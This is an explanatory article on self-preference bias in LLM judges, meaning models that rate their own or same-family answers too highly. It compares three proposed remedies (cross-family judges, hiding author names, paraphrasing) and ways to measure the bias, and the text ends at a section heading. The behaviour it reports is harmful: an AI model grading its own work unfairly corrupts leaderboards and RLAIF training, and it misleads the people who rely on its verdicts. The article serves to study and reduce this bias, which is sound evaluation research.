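# Cross-family judges, authorship masking and paraphrasing as remedies for self-preference in LLM judges

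## Self-preference in AI judges and the three proposed remedies

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, rank or compare answers written by language models. The candidate is the answer being judged, or the model that wrote it. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests, such as for a travel blog post or advice about a patient, have no answer key for a program to check against. But a judge tends to favour answers written by itself or a closely related model. Researchers and practitioners commonly propose three remedies: use a judge from a different model family, hide who wrote each answer, or reword the answers so that their style no longer reveals which model wrote them.

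### What a judge does, and where its verdicts go

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In scoring, it gives a single answer a mark, and in ranking, it puts a list of answers in order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows quadratically with the number of candidates, while absolute marks can miss small differences and shift when the judge model changes. Most of the pairwise judges they tested also favoured whichever answer came first, so careful experimenters run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers.

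*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) combines scoring and ranking in a medical evaluation. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, presented together in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked all eight. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

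The most visible use of such verdicts is comparing models, as public leaderboards like AlpacaEval do. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point to another use, which is selecting preference data. These data are pairs of answers with the better one marked, and a model in training learns from them which kinds of answers to produce more often.

Verdicts can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, called the policy, is trained on rewards or preference labels from an AI judge. In the simplest version, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Other versions first train a separate reward model on the judge's preferences and use it to score the answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026)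 studies this loop, comparing a judge that is the same model as the policy with a judge from another family. In RLAIF, a biased verdict changes the model itself rather than just its place on a leaderboard, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge favours.

### Self-preference, same-family preference and harmful self-preference

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under a common name, such as Qwen or Llama. Its members usually share data and training methods.

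Suppose a Llama model and a small Qwen model are asked "What is 17 × 6?" Llama correctly answers 102, and Qwen answers 112. If the small Qwen model then acts as judge and picks 112, it shows harmful self-preference, because it has chosen its own answer over an objectively better one. If Qwen had been right and Llama wrong, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) would call Qwen's vote for itself legitimate. If both models answered 102 with equally good working, an unbiased judge would favour neither author over many such questions. A judge that kept picking itself would show self-preference, meaning that it supports its own answers more than their quality justifies. If the judge were instead a larger Qwen model that wrote neither answer, the same surplus of votes for the small Qwen model would be same-family preference. Awuni and colleagues study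 only same-family preference, since no judge in their experiment grades its own output.

A single judge can have high rates of both legitimate and harmful votes for itself. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself, its answer was correct about 97% of the time. But it also voted for itself in 86% of the pairs where its answer was wrong. Such pairs were uncommon because it solved most of the problems, so a simple count of its votes for itself would have revealed very little about the bias.

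Many questions have no single right answer against which to check a judge's verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer begins with a disclaimer that a language model cannot see physical objects, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's gives the list without one. Human evaluators favoured the plain list, as did GPT-3.5-Turbo when used as a judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Both answers are good, and the human evaluation is the only basis for calling GPT-4's verdict biased.

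### Early evidence

Zheng and colleagues made the first measurements, using the term "self-enhancement bias" from social cognition research. They compared LLM judges' votes with human votes on six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a cleaner test was difficult because it is hard to rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality. Later work does not always repeat this caution. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which covers the testing of LLM applications, lists self-preference as a documented bias of "10-25%", which matches the two early figures.

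Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They defined self-recognition behaviourally, as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from texts by other models or by humans, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked separately which was better and which it had written. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%.

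The experimenters used fine-tuning to raise and lower self-recognition and measured how self-preference changed. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, fell on the same line. Better summaries did not explain the stronger preference, because judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models.

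Panickssery and colleagues called this evidence towards a causal link but said it did not fully validate one. They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better. Still, the causal link became the field's working hypothesis and suggested an obvious countermeasure, since a judge that cannot recognise its own answer should not be biased towards it. The researchers suggested that hiding authorship might become standard practice in prompting judges, and that paraphrasing could test the hypothesis. They also warned that the bias could grow when a model trains on its own feedback.

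### Three suspected causes

**The judge recognises its own text.** On this account, the judge picks up a cue to authorship, either an explicit label or a habit of wording, and favours the answer that carries it. In later work, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising and preferring one's own answer in cases where that answer was wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stronger self-preference on outputs that the judge identified as its own. These correlations are weaker evidence for the account than they look, because a judge asked which answer it wrote may well pick the one it prefers.

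**The judge favours text it finds predictable.** Language models assign a probability to each next word or word fragment, and perplexity measures how unpredictable a whole text is to a model. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would have written. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of chatbot answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared the votes of LLM judges with human votes in each group. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than humans did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer. If so, a judge favours its own text only because that text is usually the most predictable to it. The same preference should extend to text from related models, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges do assign higher likelihood to text from their own family. Predictability may not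 explain all self-preference, because some remained when the rubric study compared outputs with similar perplexity for the judge, clearly on programming tasks and barely on medical ones.

**A judge tends to approve answers that match its own, including its mistakes.** A model that computes 17 × 6 as 112 will also accept 112 as a judge, regardless of who wrote the answer or in what style. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in mistakes between nine judges and the models they graded. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after adjusting for the graded model's accuracy. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version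 of the questions, 51% against 41%.

These causes are hard to separate in ordinary text, because an answer in the judge's own style is easy for it to recognise and predict, and probably contains claims the judge treats as true. Some apparent favouritism is instead poor judging on hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that harmful self-preference can only show up on questions the judge got wrong, which are also the ones it is least able to grade. When they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, judges often chose that one too, and about half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

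### What each remedy could reach

Authorship masking means removing cues to who wrote an answer. The simplest form removes names, which has an effect only if the judge would otherwise see them. Names can matter a good deal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed judges' scores just by describing an item as the judge's "own selection" or as another model's. But removing names leaves the answer itself unchanged, and the judges in the medical evaluation favoured their own answers even though they saw no names.

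Paraphrasing extends masking to the text itself. Someone, usually another language model, rewords an answer while keeping its meaning, which should make the answer harder to recognize by its style. How predictable the reworded text is to the judge depends on whose style it takes. Having a neutral third model reword both answers might make them similarly predictable, whereas rewording only one could favor either answer. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test, the judge itself rewrote the rival's answer, so that both answers looked like its own work. This may give different results from putting both answers in a neutral style. Both methods keep the content, including a final answer such as "112", because the judge must still grade the same answer.

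A cross-family judge comes from a different model family than any candidate it compares or, in training, than the policy. Using one is the most commonly recommended of the three remedies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends always doing so. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family only for judging, or using a panel (several judges whose verdicts are combined) and dropping the vote of any judge that shares lineage with the system under test. A cross-family judge has no text of its own to recognise, but it may still find another family's text predictable, and families trained on similar data can share beliefs and errors. Goel and colleagues concluded that a held-out judge is not enough. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which would make changing families less useful over time.

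The table turns this reasoning into predictions, which experiments can then confirm or upset.

| Remedy | Judge sees an explicit label | Judge recognises the style | Judge favours predictable text | Judge shares beliefs and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide names | Removes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reword answers | No effect unless names go too | Reduces it | Depends on the style of the new wording | No effect |
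| Cross-family judge | Leaves no answer truthfully labelled as its own | Leaves no text of its own to recognise | Reduces it in part | Reduces it in part |

None of these remedies helps when a judge votes for wrong answers because it cannot solve the question. The evaluator then needs a more accurate judge, and Chen and colleagues found that the models best at solving a task are generally also the best at judging it. When the most capable judge available belongs to a candidate's family, following the cross-family rule means using a weaker judge, which may make more of these errors.

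## How to tell whether a remedy has reduced self-preference

The simplest test of a remedy is to compare how often a judge picks its own answer before and after the remedy is applied. If that rate falls from 82% of comparisons to 62%, the remedy could have reduced self-preference, but the rate also falls when the judge's answers get worse or when it starts choosing at random, and in neither case has the remedy made it a better judge.

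### Why a judge's win rate misleads

A judge's win rate for its own answers depends on how good they are as well as on how much it favours them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express this as a formula. Let q be the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let s be the extra credit the judge gives to its own. Then

$$P(\text{judge picks itself}) = \sigma(q + s)$$

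where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than that and negative numbers less. A judge with the better answer and no bias (q = 1, s = 0) picks itself 73% of the time. A judge with the worse answer and a strong bias (q = −1, s = 1) picks itself 50% of the time, which looks perfectly fair.

Now suppose paraphrasing drops a useful detail from the judge's answer, so q falls from 1 to 0 while s stays at 0.5. The win rate falls from 82% to 62%, as in the opening example, even though the judge is as biased as before.

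A judge's ratings of its own answers need to be compared with other judges' ratings to show whether it favors itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B, but a panel of three models from other families gave them 54.5%. In the medical evaluation by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put Opus first. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competing answers, yet it still placed its answers higher than the other judges did.

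Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the panel's win rate from the judge's. The panel is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for quality, as it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. The difference between the win rates also still depends partly on quality. With s at 0.5, it is 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but less than 2 points when q is 3, because the judge would nearly always have picked its own answer even without self-preference. A remedy that changes the quality gap can therefore change this measure.

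### Hold the answer fixed and change the judge

Another approach is to ask how different judges treat the same answer. Ansari and colleagues do this with a measure they call Answer Rank Bias. If J is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank (1 is best) that judge k gives, on question q, to the answer by model j, then

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

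The first term is the average rank from the seven outside judges, and the second is the rank the model gives its own answers. If, over many questions, the outside judges rank a model's answers 4.4 on average and the model ranks them 1.5, the bias is 4.4 − 1.5 = +2.9 places. The quality of the answers cancels out because a good answer gets good ranks from every judge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias in the study, at +2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at +0.32.

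Ranks measure self-preference better than scores do, because some judges mark more strictly than others. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the outside judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It also marked its competitors harshly, so its scores for its own answers alone would make it look biased against itself.

Researchers who need scores can estimate a judge's strictness separately from its self-preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings for more than 5,000 answers and fitted a regression that predicts each LLM judge's score from the human one. The regression accounts for how strict the judge is and how closely it follows the human ratings, then estimates the bonus the judge gives its own answers. In their illustration, humans rate two answers both 0.5, and the judge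 gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other, a bonus of 0.25. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B penalized its own answers.

Answer Rank Bias has a ceiling, so it can miss a reduction in self-preference. The published figures imply that the outside judges gave Opus an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could raise its own answers by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. A remedy might halve Opus's preference for itself but still leave its answers in first place, and the measured bias would barely change. The outside judges' ranking is also not a neutral baseline. The physician review meant to check it is unfinished, and each group of seven outside judges includes another model from the same family as the one under study. If that judge favours the model under study, the outside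 average is too favourable and the measured bias is too small.

### Separate a family's strength from its judge's favour

The choice of comparison matters just as much when the question is about families. Awuni and colleagues used four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) as both judges and candidates. Every judge compared every pair of candidates in both orders. The winner received one point and the loser none, and the two shared the point if the judge called a tie or changed its verdict with the order. Let P(j,c) be the average number of points that judge family j gave to candidate family c. It has four parts:

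$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how favorably judge j rates candidates in general, and $b_c$ is how favorably the judges as a whole rate candidate c. Any extra support that judge j gives candidate c, beyond what these terms explain, is $\gamma_{jc}$. Same-family preference for a family f is therefore $\gamma_{ff}$.

Each comparison splits one point between two candidates, so every judge's average score is 0.5. Therefore μ is 0.5 and every $a_j$ is zero. The $b_c$ terms are deviations from the average, so they sum to zero over the four candidates. The $\gamma_{jc}$ terms sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate.

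The natural way to look for bias is to read along one judge's row of the table, asking whether the Qwen judge gives more points to Qwen than to the other three families. The other three $b_c$ terms must add up to $-b_f$, and the other three γ terms in the row to $-\gamma_{ff}$, so the comparison works out as

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = (b_f + \gamma_{ff}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

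The family's strength, $b_f$, is still in the result. A strong family will look biased and a weak one fair. Reading down a column avoids this, because it asks whether Qwen's answers get more points from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. The same $b_f$ appears in all four cells and cancels:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \gamma_{ff} + \tfrac{1}{3}\gamma_{ff} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

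The figures for Qwen, the strongest family in the experiment, and Yi, the weakest, show how much difference this makes.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Points from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average from the other three judges for this family | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Row comparison | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Column comparison | 0.076 | 0.076 |

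Qwen is heavily biased and Yi needs no remedy by the row comparison, but the two are equally biased by the column comparison. Across the four families, the row result had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers, so it mostly measured answer strength. The column comparison also corresponds directly to the cross-family remedy, since it measures how much Qwen's score changes when judges from other families replace the Qwen judge.

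### Replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Neither comparison separates favouritism from poor judging on hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues used substitute answers to try to separate the two, a control they call an evaluator quality baseline.

Take the earlier question, 17 × 6, to which Llama answered 102 and the small Qwen model 112. Suppose that Qwen, as judge, gives a 60% probability to its own answer being the better one. The experimenters then swap 112 for a wrong answer from a third model, say 96, and ask Qwen to compare that with Llama's 102. If Qwen gives 96 a probability of 50%, most of its support for 112 had nothing to do with authorship, and only the remaining 10 percentage points count as self-preference. In symbols, the surplus is

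$$\Delta s = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge J votes for the first answer in the brackets, $o_J$ is its own wrong answer, $o_K$ is the substitute and $o_R$ is the better answer from a reference model. Where several models got the question wrong, the experimenters average over them. They then average the surplus over all such questions and test whether it is above zero.

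They applied this to 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's rewording study. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest, based on this and related work, that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws.

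The 89.6% reduction matches the plain average of 50 results, one for each combination of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. This average partly hides the judges that remain biased, because a judge that preferred the substitute to its own answer counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, counts as 167% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the same test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62.0%, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control. For Llama-3.3-70B, 23.3 of 65.4 points remained, and for Gemma-2-27B, less than one point of 43.2 remained.

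The control can also subtract part of the bias. If the substitute comes from a similar model, the judge may favour it for the same reasons it favours its own answer, such as familiar wording or a shared mistake. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without substitutes from the judge's own family and found little change. But the choice of substitutes does affect the results for individual judges. Averaged over three tasks, the surplus for Llama-3.3-70B was 4 points with all substitutes, 2 points with the two models closest to it in accuracy, and 13 points with substitutes that had made the same error.

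"Equally wrong" is also a loose standard when there is no answer key, because it only means that both answers lost to the same reference answer. On news summaries, GPT-4 supported the substitutes more than its own inferior summaries, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. The substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better. Conversely, if a judge's own wrong answer is more convincing than the substitute, the difference looks like self-preference.

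Even so, the baseline is useful for testing remedies, because masking and paraphrasing should reduce only the support that depends on which model wrote the answer. It can also reverse the conclusion about whether a remedy works. Some earlier work recommends asking the judge to reason step by step before it votes. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's support for its own wrong answers fell slightly, from 49.7% without reasoning to 46.6% with it, but the surplus over the substitutes rose from 9.4 points to 18.9. The figures without reasoning come from only 29 questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

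### Tests that a remedy should pass

A remedy should reduce bias when the answers being judged stay the same. They do stay the same when the remedy hides names or changes the judge. Paraphrasing changes the answers, so the outside judges have to rank the reworded versions as well. Otherwise, the judge might rank its own answer lower only because the rewording made that answer worse.

The judge should also still choose its own answer when that answer is better. A single figure for net bias can hide a failure to do so, because votes the judge wrongly gives itself can cancel out votes it wrongly withholds. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and it votes for itself in 85% of those and in 60% of the comparisons where its answer is worse. Its overall win rate is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 80%, which matches the share of comparisons where its answer is better, even though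 it chooses wrongly in most of the comparisons it should lose. Mahbub and Feng measured accuracy on the questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, but this test also requires accuracy on those where its own answer was right.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, ran a related check on a different remedy, in which the judge compares two answers on five separate criteria and the answer that wins on most of them wins overall. Measured bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still tell clearly better answers from clearly worse ones.

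Finally, the test needs a control for noise, because noise can look like bias or hide it. A judge that ranks eight answers at random will give each an average rank of 4.5, so it will appear to have a bias of +2.5 towards itself if the outside judges rank its own answers seventh, and −2.5 if they rank them second. The column comparison has the same weakness, since a judge that tossed a coin would give every family 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 where the others gave 0.421, but those two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether it favours Yi or fails to notice that Yi's answers are weaker.

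When a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers, that noise hides its bias. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did, and those pairs add nothing to the measured preference. Among pairs whose verdict stayed the same, same-family preference was 0.211, compared with 0.067 across all pairs. The higher figure is not a corrected estimate, because selecting those pairs also changes the mix of judges. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had almost exactly zero bias on pairs of equal quality, but it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of them and chose other models' answers just as rarely.

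A judge that picks at random passes the evaluator quality baseline as unbiased, because it treats its own answer and the substitute alike. To exclude such judges, Yang and colleagues give each judge 100 pairs in which one answer is better by at least 2.5 points out of 10, and require it to choose correctly in at least 80. Running the same check before and after a remedy, and reporting how often verdicts change with the order of the answers, would show whether self-preference fell because the judge became fairer or because it became more erratic.

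## Experiments that hide, reveal or falsify the author's name

Experimenters can change the name on an answer without changing the answer, so if a judge's verdict changes consistently with the name, the name must be responsible. This lets them split self-preference into two parts. A label effect comes from information about the author that accompanies the answer, such as a model's name or the words "your own". A text effect comes from features of the answer itself, such as familiar wording or shared beliefs, and remains when the judge sees no label. Hiding names can remove only the label effect, so how much this helps depends on how much of the bias comes from labels.

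### Showing judges the names of medical models

Ansari and colleagues tested this on a random 200 of their 620 clinical questions. The same eight judges ranked the same eight answers again, this time with each answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. This produced 1,600 judgments to compare with the blind ones for the same questions. If names contributed to self-preference, the judges should have favoured their own answers more when they could see the labels.

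| Judge | Bias with names hidden (places) | Bias with names shown (places) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 | −0.06 |
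| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 | +0.02 |
| All judges | +1.24 | +1.15 | −0.09 |

Showing the names reduced the average bias by 0.094 places (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), or about 8%, so hiding them slightly increased the bias in this study. The effect is small, and after a correction for testing eight judges at once, only the fall for Claude Opus 5 remained statistically significant.

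Even that fall may not mean that Opus became fairer. Opus already ranked its own answers almost as high as it could, and if the other judges ranked them a little higher once they saw the name, its measured bias would shrink without any change in how Opus judged.

### Model names carry reputations

Some evidence suggests that judges react to particular names. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of merchant risk assessments, GPT-5.1 gave Claude-4.5 slightly higher scores when it could see whose work it was grading. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) also tested false names in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten blog posts of about 200 words, using the same ten titles. All three judged the posts with no names, with the true names, and with two arrangements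 of swapped names. They voted for the best post under each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

The table shows the share of its votes that each judge cast for its own posts. A judge with no favourite among three equally good posts would give each a third of its votes.

| Judge | No names | True names | First set of false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% (labelled ChatGPT) |
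| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (labelled Claude) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (labelled Gemini) |

Gemini almost stopped voting for its own posts when they carried its name, but voted for them again when they carried Claude's. Claude voted for its own posts more often under ChatGPT's name than under no name, but its votes for them dropped to 18.5% under the second set of false names, which labelled them Gemini. Under the first set, both Claude and Gemini gave most of their votes to posts bearing a rival's name, although Saraf and colleagues write that these judges favoured text they believed to be their own. Whichever model was judging, posts got more votes under Claude's name and fewer under Gemini's, and this mattered more than whether the name was the judge's own.

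True names are a poor test of self-preference because a judge may also respond to a name's general reputation. Claude's votes for itself rose by 13.3 points when the true names appeared, but ChatGPT's votes for Claude also rose, by 11 points, so most of Claude's gain could be due to reputation. The study used only ten titles and reports no significance tests, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the swings in votes are large, at up to 50 points.

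In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar hierarchy when they asked ten models to guess which of the ten had written a text. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the 500-word texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. The models that wrote out their reasoning often described GPT and Claude as top-tier and linked good writing to those families.

Hiding names can therefore make rankings fairer even when measured self-preference stays the same. If every judge, including Gemini, marks Gemini down by the same amount on seeing its name, Gemini unfairly drops in the rankings, but the gap between its score for itself and the other judges' scores for it doesn't change. So the small change in the medical study doesn't rule out an effect of names on the rankings.

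### Replacing names with "your own" and "another"

Chae and colleagues designed an experiment that removes both reputations and writing style. They gave ten models a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored the resulting 300 lists from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, dimensionality (how far the elements depend on each other) and tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling). The models wrote none of the text they judged, so there was no prose style to recognise.

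In the blind round, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for each judge's generosity and the quality of each model's selections. With these adjustments, self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

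Those two judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every dimension. Like random ranking, such uniform scoring can look like self-preference when the other judges consider a judge's own selections weak. A second analysis kept all ten judges but allowed the effect to differ between them, and the average effect of 0.18 was no longer distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.08 to +0.44). Because the judges varied widely, this result is better evidence against a strong shared bias than against bias in any one judge.

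The second round added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and one from another model that the judge had scored almost identically when blind. The judge then saw every selection separately, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Each description was true half the time. This is a 2×2 design, because it crosses two possible authors with two possible labels, and it produced these average scores:

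| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 (true) | 4.50 (false) |
| Another model | 4.91 (false) | 4.48 (true) |

The score changes by about 0.43 across each row, where only the label differs, but barely moves down each column, where only the real author differs. The second result is partly built in, since the pairs had matching blind scores. With true labels alone, a judge's higher score for its own selection could come from the label or from something it liked in the selection. The false labels help separate these explanations, because another model's selection gained just as much from the words "your own". The label effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

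Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with each judge's blind scores. On average, the ten judges raised their scores by about 0.15 points for selections labelled as their own and lowered them by about 0.28 for those labelled as another model's, so most of the gap came from the lowered scores. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "another" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both.

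The penalty may be for being a language model at all, rather than for being *another* model, because the label also identifies the selector as a language model and "your own selection" does not do so explicitly. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested labels of that kind by adding a sentence to each answer that attributed it to a human, a human expert or a language model. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, judges ranked expert labels first, then human ones, then language-model ones. A third label in the story experiment, such as "a language model", would help separate the two explanations.

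The effect also appeared in ordinary prose, but it was weaker. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% for the story selections. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points.

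### Why names and the word "own" gave different results

Labels clearly helped the judge's own work in the story experiment and slightly hurt it in the medical one. One difference is that the story judges scored selections one at a time, while the medical judges ranked eight answers together. A small rise in score may not change a ranking if the answers are far apart. But a label effect of 0.43 on the seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.36 on the medical study's scale of 0 to 5. Five of the eight medical models had average scores within 0.25 points of each other, so an effect that size could have moved an answer past several others.

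Five of the judges also had room to raise their own answers, which they placed between about third and seventh on average when judging blind, yet none increased its bias by more than 0.02 places. Saraf and colleagues' results also count against this explanation, since names changed their judges' choices of a best post far more than they changed the scores.

A more likely explanation is that a product name means "mine" only to a judge that connects the name with itself, while the words "your own selection" need no such connection. Bai and colleagues asked their models who they were, and all but one named the correct family every time. The models had more trouble with exact names. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as fake because, according to its training data, no such model had been released. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, used indirect questions and found large differences between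 models. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano almost never did.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that GPT-4o's preference for its own name depended on which model it was told it was. They asked it to match positive and negative words with its own name or a rival's, so that 50% would mean no preference. On the public website, where hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, it sorted 90% of the words in its own favour against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API that most researchers use, without those instructions, the figures were 51% and 53%. They rose back above 90% when a line was added identifying the model as ChatGPT. When the line instead identified it as the rival, it favoured the rival almost every time.

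The effect was similar but smaller when the models gave advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot running on GPT and 4.61 to one running on Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. If GPT-5.6 Sol does not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, showing it that name should have little effect on self-preference. The medical experiment could test this by telling each judge which model it is, or by replacing the names with "your own answer" and "another model's answer".

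The medical answers, unlike the story selections, were also full prose, which may have given the judges enough to act on before any name appeared. The medical judges' bias was already 1.24 places when blind, whereas the story judges started with roughly none. If a judge can already tell which answer is its own, a label adds little. Chae and colleagues connect their results to the self-recognition account in this way, explaining that the story selections gave too weak a signal for judges to tell their own from others' until the labels identified them.

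But judges probably don't recognise their own text reliably enough for this. GPT-4 could usually pick out its own summary from a pair in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, but Bai and colleagues used a harder test, showing models one text at a time and asking whether they had written it. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When the models had to choose the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Judges may therefore prefer their own prose without identifying it as theirs. If so, a name they connected with themselves should still have added to the bias. The better explanation is that they didn't make that connection, though nobody has yet confirmed this for these judges.

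### What hiding names removes

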